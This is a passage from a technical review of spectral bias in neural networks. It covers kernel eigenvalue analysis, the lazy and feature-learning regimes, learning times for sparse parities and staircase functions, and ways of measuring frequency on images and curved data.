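Ainslie and colleagues treat spectral bias as a property of $K_M$, the linear operator that governs each update, although it is sometimes described as a property of neural networks in general. Each frequency has its own learning speed only if the operator's eigenvectors are single waves and their eigenvalues differ. A bias towards low frequencies also requires the eigenvalues to fall as frequency rises.

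Simple models show how each condition can fail. A model $y=wx$ with one trainable number $w$ has only one learning speed. If the target oscillates, the model fits it badly because it cannot represent the target, not because it learns some frequencies later than others. The models described earlier, which add up fixed waves, learn every included frequency at the same speed only if the sample points make the waves orthogonal. With other sample points, the eigenvectors are mixtures of waves, and the error at a single frequency can rise before it falls.

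The training data alone can make a model learn low frequencies first. Suppose the model is a single matrix that maps the forcing (the input of the Poisson equation) to the solution. Its error at frequency $k$ decays at a rate equal to the variance of the forcing at that frequency. With white forcing, which has equal variance at all frequencies, the model learns all frequencies at the same speed. With smooth forcing, whose variance falls as $k^{-4}$, frequency 10 takes 10,000 times as long as frequency 1. Poisson's equation also shrinks high frequencies, because the solution at frequency $k$ is roughly the forcing divided by $k^2$, but this affects only the target and not the order in which this model learns it.

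Ainslie and colleagues then trained larger models on forcings sampled at 128 grid points, using Adam for 12,000 steps. To test whether an eigenvector is a single wave, they measured how many waves it effectively spreads over. This count is 1 for a single wave and about 43 for a random direction. The count was 1 in a linear Fourier neural operator, whose layers multiply each wave's coefficient by trainable weights, and between 1 and about 10 in a nonlinear version. It was about 43 in fully connected networks, so their eigenvectors were no more related to frequency than random directions are. In those networks, the error at every frequency in the poorly fitted range reached its final level at about the same step.

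The fully connected networks still had slow directions. In the one with a nonlinear activation, trained on white forcing, 60% of the remaining squared error lay along eigenvectors whose error shrank by less than 0.001% per step, which means over 100,000 steps to reduce it by a factor of $e$. These slow directions exist only because the training examples share parameters. When Ainslie and colleagues removed the terms that couple one example to another, none of the error lay along directions that slow, so an analysis that looks at one example at a time would miss them.

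It is also unreliable to infer that each wave has its own learning speed from a kernel that is almost diagonal in the Fourier basis, though this is a common check. When the diagonal entries are nearly equal, even tiny off-diagonal entries are enough to mix the eigenvectors completely. The nonlinear fully connected network passed the check because its kernel was close to a multiple of the identity, but its eigenvectors were effectively random.

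These measurements describe the last 100 steps of training on one equation, so they locate the final error but don't predict the whole course of learning. The definition applies more widely, and it explains why the Jacobi method removes high-frequency error first. Its update operator is built from the Poisson matrix, whose largest eigenvalues belong to the highest-frequency waves. Each iteration of the weighted form shrinks the error in the upper half of the frequencies by at least a factor of three, while the smooth error hardly changes. For a wide ReLU network on the circle, the largest eigenvalues belong to the lowest-frequency waves, so low-frequency error shrinks first.

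## Networks whose features change during training

The learning times on the circle assume a constant tangent kernel $K$, but in many networks the kernel changes as the parameters move. An eigenvalue may grow from its initial value $\lambda$, so that learning finishes earlier than $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ predicts. The eigenvectors may also rotate, and a wave that is no longer an eigenvector has no learning speed of its own. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, who derived the speeds for preconditioned training, write each speed as a function of the remaining error and call convergence in this regime largely an open question.

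A model with two parameters per wave shows how large the effect can be. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_k u_kv_k\,\phi_k(x),$$

where the waves $\phi_k$ are orthogonal on the data and have unit length, and let the loss be half the mean squared residual. Every wave starts with $u=s$ and $v=0$, so the output starts at zero. The kernel's eigenvalue for wave $k$ is $u^2+v^2$. Gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ at its starting value $s^2$, so once the coefficient $uv$ has reached the value $c$, the eigenvalue is

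$$\lambda=\sqrt{s^4+4c^2}.$$

If the target coefficient is 1 and $s=10$, the eigenvalue rises from 100 to 100.02 during training, and the fixed kernel correctly predicts the time to reduce the error to 5%, about 0.03. With the same target and $s=0.1$, the eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 2, and training takes about 4.5 rather than the 300 predicted by the fixed kernel.

The order of learning changes too. All waves in this model start with the same eigenvalue, so a fixed kernel would learn them at the same speed. When the features change, the network learns waves with larger target coefficients first, whatever their frequencies. With $s=0.1$, a wave with target coefficient 0.1 takes a time of about 33 to learn, seven times as long as the wave with coefficient 1.

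### How the starting scale selects the regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a model with its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around the starting parameters. The two always agree at the very start of training. In lazy training, or the fixed-kernel regime, they stay close until training stops. In the feature-learning regime they separate because the kernel changes substantially. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

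$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $f_0$ is the starting output, $Df_0$ its first derivative with respect to the parameters and $D^2f_0$ its second. The condition says that the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change much. In the two-parameter model $\kappa$ is the target coefficient divided by $s^2$, which is 0.01 for $s=10$ and 100 for $s=0.1$.

Multiplying the output by a factor $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$, provided the starting output stays near zero. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, multiplying all starting weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Doubling the starting weights of a four-layer network therefore makes $\kappa$ 16 times smaller. Large starting weights lead to lazy training and small ones to feature learning.

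The regime depends on how the network's output is scaled as well as on its width. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a multiplier $a(m)$ in front of their sum, Chizat and colleagues show that $\kappa$ is at most of order $m^{-1/2}+1/(m\,a(m))$. With the multiplier $1/\sqrt m$, which Arora and colleagues used for their fixed-kernel theorem, this bound goes to zero as the network widens. With the multiplier $1/m$, the second term stays at 1, and even an infinitely wide network can learn features.

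The gap between the real and linearised outputs also depends on how long training lasts. One of their theorems bounds it by a multiple of $T^2/\alpha$ after $T$ steps. On the circle, learning frequency $k$ takes on the order of $k^2$ steps, so the bound grows as $k^4$ and is weakest for the frequencies that take longest to learn. A second theorem removes the dependence on time for networks that can fit every example, but it requires an $\alpha$ that scales as the smallest kernel eigenvalue to the power $-3/2$.

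In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, lazy training usually hurt performance. A two-layer network learning a function made from three ReLU units in 100 dimensions generalised worse with larger initial weights, until it matched its linearisation. Convolutional networks for image classification also lost accuracy when a large output scale forced them into the lazy regime. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks.

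### Kernels that turn towards the target

Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, found that when a network learns features, the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel turn towards the target, and the network's output lies almost entirely in their span. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) shows the same alignment in a six-layer network that learned whether a point in a square lies inside a central disc. After some training, the disc's boundary was visible in the leading eigenfunctions. The 20th eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2% within 2,000 iterations, so the network learned directions unrelated to the classes more slowly relative to the leading one.

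If the kernel changed only in scale during training, learning would speed up equally in every direction, and a single factor would correct the predicted times. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 500 units that separated odd from even digits. Training with the frozen initial kernel was much slower than training the network, and it was still slower after they scaled the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one.

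Their toy model shows where the extra speed comes from. It adjusts the kernel's features by gradient descent so as to reduce the next step's loss, at a rate $\gamma$. If $K_0$ is the initial kernel and $\mathbf e$ the remaining error, the kernel at any time is

$$K=K_0+\gamma\,(\mathbf y\mathbf y^{\mathsf T}-\mathbf e\mathbf e^{\mathsf T}),$$

and it ends at $K_0+\gamma\,\mathbf y\mathbf y^{\mathsf T}$. Compared with the fixed kernel, the loss falls faster by an amount proportional to $\gamma\left[(\mathbf y\cdot\mathbf e)^2-\|\mathbf e\|^4\right]$. This is positive whenever the output overlaps positively with the error that remains.

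The added term speeds up learning of one pattern, the target as a whole. If the target is $\sin x+\sin3x+\sin5x$, that pattern contains all three waves in equal amounts. Where the term dominates, an error shaped like the target shrinks without changing shape, so the network learns all three waves at the same rate. Strong alignment can therefore weaken the tendency to learn the target's low-frequency waves before its high-frequency ones.

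In some networks, the kernel takes on its final eigenvectors while it is still tiny, before the loss starts to fall. Afterwards only its overall size grows. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. The trained network then computes the same function as a fixed-kernel method that uses the final kernel. They saw this in networks with small starting weights and whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), and found that other inputs can weaken it. Predicting the outcome requires the final kernel, which in general is available only after training.

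### How feature learning changes the exponents

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated how a kernel that changes during training alters the power law by which the loss falls. They order the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel from fastest to slowest learned, and assume that the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-\alpha}$ and that the part of the target beyond eigenfunction $k$ contributes a loss that falls as $k^{-\alpha\beta}$. A larger $\beta$ means an easier task for the initial kernel. By time $t$, a fixed kernel has learned the eigenfunctions up to about $k=t^{1/\alpha}$, so the loss falls as $t^{-\beta}$.

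Their model is a linear network with two trained layers on top of these eigenfunctions. Let its loss fall as $t^{-\chi}$. If $\beta<1$, the kernel grows as $t^{1-\chi}$ instead of settling down. Adding up this growth over time, the model has learned the eigenfunctions up to about

$$k=t^{(2-\chi)/\alpha}$$

by time $t$, which leaves a loss of $t^{-\beta(2-\chi)}$. The two expressions for the loss agree only if

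$$\chi=\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.5$ the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and for very hard tasks it nearly doubles. For $\beta\ge1$ it stays at $\beta$, although feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

Solving for $t$ gives the learning times. For a ReLU network on the circle, $\alpha=2$, and the time to learn frequency $k$ grows as $k^{1+\beta}$ when $\beta<1$, compared with $k^2$ for a fixed kernel. A target whose Fourier coefficients fall as $1/k$ has $\beta=0.5$, so learning frequency 100 takes about 1,000 times as long as learning frequency 1, compared with 10,000 times for the fixed kernel. The network still learns low frequencies first, because the kernel's growth speeds up learning at all frequencies.

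Bordelon and colleagues tested the exponents on the circle with four-layer networks of 512 units per layer, and the loss followed the prediction closely for several targets and activations. On an enlarged set of handwritten digits, the initial kernel gave $\beta=0.3$, and the predicted exponent of 0.46 fitted well. On an enlarged version of the CIFAR photographs, the loss first followed the prediction and later fell faster. These tests measured the total loss, so they support the frequency law only indirectly. The theory also leaves out the constants, assumes the squared loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, and covers only networks that recombine their initial features without creating new ones.

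The model builds on *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), which treats the features as random and fixed and gives exponents that differ substantially from those of networks that learn features. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) derives when training changes the power law that a hidden representation's variance spectrum follows. In the lazy regime, the exponent stays nearly the same. When feature learning is strong and the first-layer weights start much smaller than the second layer's, the spectrum splits into four ranges, so a single exponent no longer describes it.

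### Parities and the early gradient

Other analyses start from the gradient at initialisation and use a Fourier expansion for inputs whose $d$ coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of coordinates,

$$f(\mathbf x)=\sum_S\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i .$$

A product's degree, the number of coordinates in it, plays the role of frequency. Flipping one randomly chosen coordinate changes the sign of a product of degree $k$ with probability $k/d$, so products of high degree vary quickly. Different products are orthogonal under uniformly random inputs, as different waves are on evenly spaced points.

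A sparse parity is a single product of $k$ coordinates, and the learner has to find out which ones. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied how networks learn it. Consider one ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 and a loss that rewards correlation between the output and the label $y$. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for weight $i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb E\left[y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\Big(\sum_jx_j\ge0\Big)\right].$$

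If coordinate $i$ belongs to the parity, the two copies of $x_i$ cancel and leave a product of degree $k-1$. If it doesn't, the product has degree $k+1$. Each entry of the gradient is therefore, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the unit's on/off pattern, and the coefficients of degree $k-1$ are larger than those of degree $k+1$.

For a parity of $k=4$ out of $d=51$ coordinates, the gradient has size 0.00115 at the four relevant coordinates and 0.00007 at the others. On a single example, each gradient entry is $-1$, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging about 380,000 examples reduces this noise to 0.00115. For a parity of two coordinates, the gradient at the relevant coordinates has size 0.056, and 160 examples are enough. In general, the size at the relevant coordinates falls as $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed grows as $d^{k-1}$.

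A weak starting gradient also produces a long plateau in the loss. Barak and colleagues show this with an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each of a separate block of $d/k$ coordinates, with one relevant coordinate per block. Under gradient flow each relevant weight obeys $dw/dt=w^{k-1}$ and the others don't move. For $k=4$ and a start at $w=1$,

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}},$$

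which becomes infinite at $t=1/2$. The weight takes 75% of that time to double and 99% of it to grow tenfold. To get the sign of the product right, a relevant weight has to outweigh the rest of its block, which for blocks of 100 coordinates means growing about tenfold. The network thus spends about 99% of its training time guessing at close to chance, although the relevant weights grow throughout.

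Ordinary networks showed similar plateaus. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of two to four coordinates out of 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For each combination, the networks solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs with at least one of the four step sizes tried. In a million runs of one task, none finished early by luck, as a random search sometimes would. The largest change in any weight grew steadily while the loss stayed flat.

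The theorem for ReLU networks covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires an even $k$, an odd $d$, starting weights of $\pm1$ and batches of more than $d^k$ examples. With batches that large, the relevant coordinates show up in the first step, so the computation goes into a large batch rather than many steps.

A fixed kernel does much worse on this problem. Barak and colleagues show that a fixed set of features can fit every parity of $k$ coordinates only if the number of features, or the size of their weights, grows with the number of possible parities. For $k=4$ and $d=51$ there are 249,900 possible parities. A narrow network can therefore learn the parity only by changing its features.

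### Staircases and leaps

The time to learn a product also depends on what else the target contains. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the parity $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ with the staircase

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

The first term gives a strong gradient on the weights for $x_1$. Once those weights have grown, $x_1x_2$ acts on $x_2$ much like a term of degree 1, and the network learns the later terms of the staircase in the same way. The parity has no lower-degree terms, so the network has to find all four coordinates at once.

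The leap measures this. It is the largest number of new coordinates that any product in the target adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step, needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The table compares three targets of degree 6.

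| Target | Leap | Steps for the network | Steps at $d=100$ | Samples for any fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 | at least order $d^6$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 | at least order $d^6$ |
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | 10 billion | at least order $d^6$ |

On the circle, a wide network takes as long to learn $\sin5x$ whether or not the target also contains $\sin3x$. When features change during training, the product of six coordinates takes 100 million times as many steps to learn on its own as it does as the highest-degree term of a staircase function. Low-degree terms still tend to be learned first, but degree alone doesn't determine how long a term takes to learn.

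Abbe and colleagues illustrated the conjecture by training a network of 300 sigmoid units on a target with products of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14 in 100 dimensions. The loss fell in stages, separated by plateaus that lasted roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ training steps, as the conjecture predicts for jumps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

The proven theorem is narrower than the conjecture. It requires Gaussian inputs, a target in which each product contains the previous one, and jumps of at least 2. It also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other, with projection keeping the weights within limits. The conjecture requires independent coordinates and a target that depends on only a few of them, and it allows for rare exceptional targets. Independence between examples also matters. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) reports parity experiments with $d=50$ and inputs that follow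 a random walk. With a loss suited to such sequences, a network learned a parity of five coordinates from a moderate number of examples. If successive inputs differ in one coordinate, the label flips exactly when that coordinate belongs to the parity, so label changes reveal which coordinates the parity contains.

A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that a network learns everything gradually, because many abrupt jumps can add up to a smooth curve. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, train a network on a target that sums many units with different weights. The network learns each unit suddenly, at a time they can identify, and if the weights follow a power law, so does the total loss. According to *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), their result requires noiseless targets, no regularisation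 and networks that are narrow relative to the input dimension.

### Fourier phases of the input image

The $d^{k-1}$ pattern also appears in a study of image frequencies rather than response frequencies. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) take the Fourier transform of each input and separate the sizes of its coefficients (amplitudes) from their angles (phases). If the image statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only the phases carry higher-order structure such as edges.

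A small network was trained to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested on patches with and without the phases swapped between the classes. At first it did equally well on both sets, so it was using the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches because it had learned to use the phases.

To measure how hard phases are to learn, they trained a single unit to tell apart two classes of signals with $N$ pixels that differ only in the distribution of the phase at one frequency. If all frequencies have the same average power (isotropic inputs), online stochastic gradient descent fails with far fewer than $N^3$ steps and succeeds with far more than $N^3\log^2N$. The classes differ only in fourth-order statistics, so the gradient towards the signal grows as the cube of the unit's overlap with it. The relevant weight in the four-factor network above obeys the same cubic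 law. A random start has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the gradient is almost zero at first. The required number of steps is about $N^3$ whichever frequency carries the difference.

In natural images, low image frequencies have far more power than high ones. Ricci and colleagues calculate that if the altered frequency is among the strong ones, with a variance of order $\sqrt N$, its contribution to the initial loss rises from order $1/N^2$ to order $1/N$. Gradient descent should then find the strong frequencies, including the altered one, in a number of steps roughly proportional to $N$. This works even if both classes have the same amplitudes, because the strong frequencies narrow the search.

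The $N^3$ result is a theorem, but the speed-up is a conjecture in the full paper because Ricci and colleagues did not calculate the effect of gradient noise. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they write that they prove the speed-up. A simulation with $N=300$ agrees with the conjecture about the first stage. The unit found the strong frequencies by about 100,000 steps, but the loss began to fall only after about a million steps, which is still well below $N^3$, or 27 million.

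Experiments on real images support the same conclusion. Setting all Fourier amplitudes to 1 slowed the start of learning. Learning started much faster when both texture classes had the same natural amplitudes than when all amplitudes were 1. The pattern held for two-layer networks on textures and for an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 photographs. On CIFAR-100, it held with both stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

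The $N^3$ law concerns image frequencies, so it neither supports nor contradicts the $k^2$ law. Ricci and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they describe the frequencies in Rahaman and colleagues' work as those of the data, when they are response frequencies.

### Exponents and step counts

None of these results can be used to predict, before training starts, the wall-clock time or number of steps an ordinary network will need. The laws give powers of $t$, $d$ or $N$ but leave out the constants. Fitting the constants on small problems isn't enough, because the exponent can also change. Barak and colleagues found that the power law for the parities they studied got steeper at larger $d$, so extrapolating from small problems would have underestimated the training time.

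*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, 2025) comes closest to a forecast. The method approximates training from very small weights as two alternating steps. Inactive units slowly turn towards a useful direction until one activates, and then the active units quickly reduce the loss. The predicted order, timing and size of each drop in the loss match experiments on several two-layer architectures. For networks with a quadratic activation that learn addition modulo a fixed number, the paper shows that the Fourier features appear in decreasing order of coefficient size, as in the two-parameter model. The method applies only to two-layer networks with small starting weights, which excludes most networks in use.

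Learning times predicted from a fixed kernel sometimes hold even when a network's features change during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) derives how long a ReLU network with 8,192 hidden units, trained to denoise its training points, takes to memorise them. The predicted time is inversely proportional to a kernel eigenvalue. The measured times followed this scaling with a lazy initialisation and were also consistent with it with a feature-learning initialisation. The derivation uses only the kernel's behaviour at short distances, which training may change less than it changes the leading eigenfunctions. The experiment used random Gaussian points in 64 dimensions, so the scaling may not hold for structured data, with which the kernel can align more.

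## Measuring frequencies on curved data and on images

The predicted learning times all require knowing the target function's frequency. On a circle or an interval, this is the number of cycles. Real inputs such as photographs occupy a thin, curved part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and a function's frequency along that part can differ greatly from its frequency in the surrounding space. A full Fourier transform is also infeasible, since 784 pixels with only two frequencies each would give $2^{784}$ coefficients. Tests on real data therefore use substitutes for frequency, and most of these tests can check the order in which a network learns frequencies but not how fast it learns them.

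### Waves along a flower

Rahaman and colleagues built a case in which one can compute both frequencies. A number $z$ between 0 and 1 sets a position on a curve in the plane,

$$\gamma_L(z)=\left(1+\tfrac12\sin2\pi Lz\right)(\cos2\pi z,\ \sin2\pi z).$$

For $L=0$ the curve is the unit circle, and for larger $L$ it is a flower with $L$ petals. The target is a function of $z$, but the network receives only the point $\gamma_L(z)$, so it has to find a function $f$ on the plane for which $f(\gamma_L(z))$ matches the target.

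Petals turn slow functions of the plane into fast functions of $z$. The distance from the origin, for example, doesn't oscillate in the plane at all, but along the curve it completes $L$ cycles. In general, a plane wave $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x}$ becomes $e^{i\mathbf k\cdot\gamma(z)}$ on the curve, and the amount of the wave $e^{ilz}$ that it contains is

$$P(l,\mathbf k)=\int_0^1e^{i(\mathbf k\cdot\gamma(z)-lz)}\,dz .$$

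At high frequencies the integrand oscillates quickly and cancels itself out, except near points where its phase momentarily stops changing. Setting the derivative of the phase to zero gives

$$l=\mathbf k\cdot\gamma'(z).$$

The frequency along the curve is at most the frequency in the plane times the speed $|\gamma'(z)|$ at which $\gamma(z)$ moves through the plane. If several coordinates describe the data instead of one, the frequency along the data becomes a vector $\mathbf l=J(z)\,\mathbf k$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of $\gamma$.

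On the circle the speed is $2\pi$, so a target with 200 cycles needs plane waves with a frequency of at least 200. On the sides of the petals the curve moves about $\sqrt{1+L^2/4}$ times as fast, which lowers the minimum frequency to about 89 for 4 petals, 39 for 10 and 25 for 16. These minimums apply only where the curve is fastest. At the inner ends of the petals it moves at half the speed of the circle, so a wave of 200 cycles needs a frequency of 400 there. With 16 petals, only about 3% of the data lie where the curve is slower than the circle.

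To test this, Rahaman and colleagues trained the six-layer network from their sine-wave experiment for 50,000 steps of Adam on 1,000 points, evenly spaced in $z$. The target was a sum of ten waves of equal amplitude with 20, 40 and so on up to 200 cycles. They compared curves with 0, 4, 10 and 16 petals, averaging over ten runs with random phases. With more petals, the spectral bias was clearly weaker and the total error fell faster.

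This experiment tests the order of learning and shows roughly how the gaps between frequencies shrink. It doesn't test a predicted speed, because the results are colour maps without learning times, and the relation $l=\mathbf k\cdot\gamma'(z)$ concerns only which functions exist. If the earlier law for uneven data on a circle, in which time grows as $\kappa^2/p$, carries over to other curves, it suggests the size of the effect. Where the curve moves $s$ times as fast, the wave's frequency per unit length and the density of the data both fall by a factor of $s$, so the wave should take $1/s$ as long to learn. With 16 petals, the wave would be learned about 8 times as fast on the fastest stretches, compared with 64 times if only the frequency mattered.

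Rahaman and colleagues also tested classification by turning single waves of 50 to 400 cycles into two classes and training the same network with the cross-entropy loss. For a given wave, accuracy rose with the number of petals. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a point by its closest training examples, didn't necessarily improve with more petals, so adding petals doesn't simply make the task easier for every method. Two networks trained on 200 cycles and 20 petals were both almost perfect on the curve but very different elsewhere in the plane, where the loss doesn't constrain them.

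They looked for the same effect on handwritten digits by giving networks random labels, which contain all frequencies equally. One network received images from an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures to 64 numbers and reconstructs them. The other received random points from a flat 64-dimensional region of the same 784-dimensional space. Random labels were harder to fit on the flat region. However, the experiment measured how fast the total loss fell, not how fast the networks learned each frequency, and the two sets of inputs differ in more than curvature.

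*Addressing Spectral Bias of Deep Neural Networks by Multi-Grade Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the regression on curves with frequencies twice as high. It compares ordinary training with training in successive stages, called grades. In its experiments on sums of waves, the first grade learned the low frequencies, the second the middle ones and later grades the high ones. Ordinary training learned the frequencies in the same order but took much longer on the high ones.

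### One direction at a time

For images, Xu and colleagues replaced the full transform in 2018 with a transform along a single direction. They chose the first principal component $\mathbf p$, the direction in which the training images vary most. Each image $\mathbf x_i$ then has one coordinate, $\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf x_i$, and the coefficient of its label $y_i$ at frequency $k$ is

$$\hat y_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,e^{-2\pi ik\,\mathbf p\cdot\mathbf x_i}.$$

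Computing the same sum for the network's output gives a relative error at each frequency. The experiments used 10,000 images each from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a fully connected tanh network and a small convolutional ReLU network. At the main peaks of the spectrum, both networks learned the low frequencies first on both data sets. In 2019, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in other directions and for other outputs.

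The projection tests the order of learning, but it captures only part of the function. The sum averages the labels at each coordinate along $\mathbf p$, so it can miss fast oscillations in other directions. The spectrum also depends on how the images are spread along $\mathbf p$. If every image had the label 1, the spectrum would still be concentrated at low frequencies, because the coordinates are spread fairly smoothly.

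### Splitting the error into low and high frequencies

The 2019 work by Xu and colleagues also used a method that covers all directions at once. It replaces each label by a weighted average of the labels of nearby images,

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_jy_j\,e^{-|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j|^2/2\delta},\qquad y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}},$$

where $C_i$ makes the weights add up to 1. Averaging with Gaussian weights multiplies the spectrum by a Gaussian, which suppresses frequencies well above $1/\sqrt\delta$. A very large $\delta$ leaves only the average label, and a very small one leaves every label unchanged. Treating the network's output in the same way gives a relative error for each part, $e_{\text{low}}$ and $e_{\text{high}}$.

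Xu and colleagues applied this to a fully connected network on MNIST, and to a small convolutional network and VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In every case and for a wide range of $\delta$, $e_{\text{low}}$ fell much faster than $e_{\text{high}}$. This is good evidence that these networks learn low frequencies first, because the two errors would stay equal if a network learned all frequencies at the same speed.

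An appendix describes a second test that comes closer to measuring time. It tracks the distance between the network's output and the low-frequency part of the labels. If the network learns low frequencies first, this distance should fall and then rise, and the turning point should come earlier for larger $\delta$. Both predictions held for all three networks.

However, they would also hold without any spectral bias. Suppose the output is $c$ times the target, with $c$ growing from 0 to 1, so all frequencies are learned equally fast. If the filter removes high frequencies and keeps a share $q$ of the target's energy, the squared distance between the output and the target's low-frequency part is proportional to $q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2$. This is smallest at $c=q$ and rises afterwards. A larger $\delta$ lowers $q$, so the turning point comes earlier. The test can therefore rule out learning from high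 to low frequencies, but it can't distinguish learning from low to high from learning all frequencies equally fast. Xu and colleagues also divided the turning times in each run by the longest one and didn't compare them with a predicted law.

Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, reduced the comparison to one number. They choose the cutoff so that half the target's variance lies below it. With $E_{\text{low}}$ and $E_{\text{high}}$ for the squared error on each side, weighted by the density of the data, the spectral bias is

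$$SB=\frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}}.$$

A network that outputs only the average of the target has $SB=0$, and the value stays at 0 if the network learns all frequencies at the same speed. A positive value therefore shows that the network has learned more of the low-frequency half. On a dense, regular grid, one can compute the errors with a discrete Fourier transform. For scattered points, Kiessling and Thor estimate the low-frequency error from a sum over pairs of examples. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of examples but only linearly with the dimension. The method also requires the data density, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their experiments use one or two input dimensions.

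For a ReLU network learning a step-like function with fast ripples, $SB$ was about 0.7 throughout training, so about 85% of the remaining error was at high frequencies. For a network learning the colours of a photograph from pixel coordinates, $SB$ exceeded 0.8 for most of training.

$SB$ measures how the error is split between frequencies below and above the cutoff, not how fast the network learns. If the target had one frequency on each side of the cutoff and the speeds $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were fixed, $SB$ would equal $\tanh((\lambda_1-\lambda_2)t)$ and climb towards 1. The measured value levelled off, so fixed speeds don't describe late training there. Deeper networks had a higher $SB$ but a smaller total error. For example, a network with an error of 0.02 below the cutoff and 0.08 above it has $SB=0.6$, while one with errors of 0.001 and 0.019 has $SB=0.9$, although it has learned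 both halves better.

### Other functions in place of waves

Frequency can also be defined as the rank of an eigenfunction of a kernel on the data, rather than by waves in image space. Rahaman and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two inputs. On 50 evenly spaced points, its eigenvectors look like sine waves whose frequency rises as the eigenvalue falls. On images from two MNIST classes, they added noise to the labels, mostly along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. After about 200 steps, the network had fitted the true labels and its error on them was at its lowest. It then fitted the noise. The experiment tests the order in which the network learns and gives only one learning time.

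*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias more generally, as the error shrinking faster along eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues, for a suitable operator. The definition covers both waves and the Gaussian kernel's eigenfunctions, but it makes "low frequency" depend on the choice of operator.

The data can also determine the order in which a network learns frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias is really a bias towards the principal modes of the data set, the patterns that account for most of its variation. In very deep networks whose kernel stays close to its starting value, the kernel's eigenvectors align with these modes. In the paper's example, a one-dimensional input passes through random sine features with frequencies normally distributed around $\mu$. Low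 frequencies come first when $\mu=0$, as in the wide sine network described earlier, but frequencies near $\mu$ should come first when $\mu$ is large.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, worked out such an ordering for real images. They use the principal components of the images, scaled to unit variance, and Hermite polynomials, which for one component $z$ begin with $1$, $z$ and $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Their approximation says that products of these polynomials are nearly eigenfunctions of any kernel that doesn't change when one rotates all the inputs together. If a product has degree $\alpha_i$ in component $i$, whose variance is $\gamma_i$, its eigenvalue is

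$$\lambda=c_{\ell}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad \ell=\sum_i\alpha_i ,$$

where $c_\ell$ depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. They prove this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and it also fits three image data sets well.

The formula can rank a quadratic function ahead of a linear one. Suppose $c_1=c_2=1$ and two components have variances 1 and 0.1. The quadratic function of the first component then has eigenvalue 1, and the linear function of the second has eigenvalue 0.1. This still looks like spectral bias in the original units, because the linear function is steeper. When both functions are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the data, the linear function has a slope of about 3.2 and the quadratic has a typical slope of 1.4.

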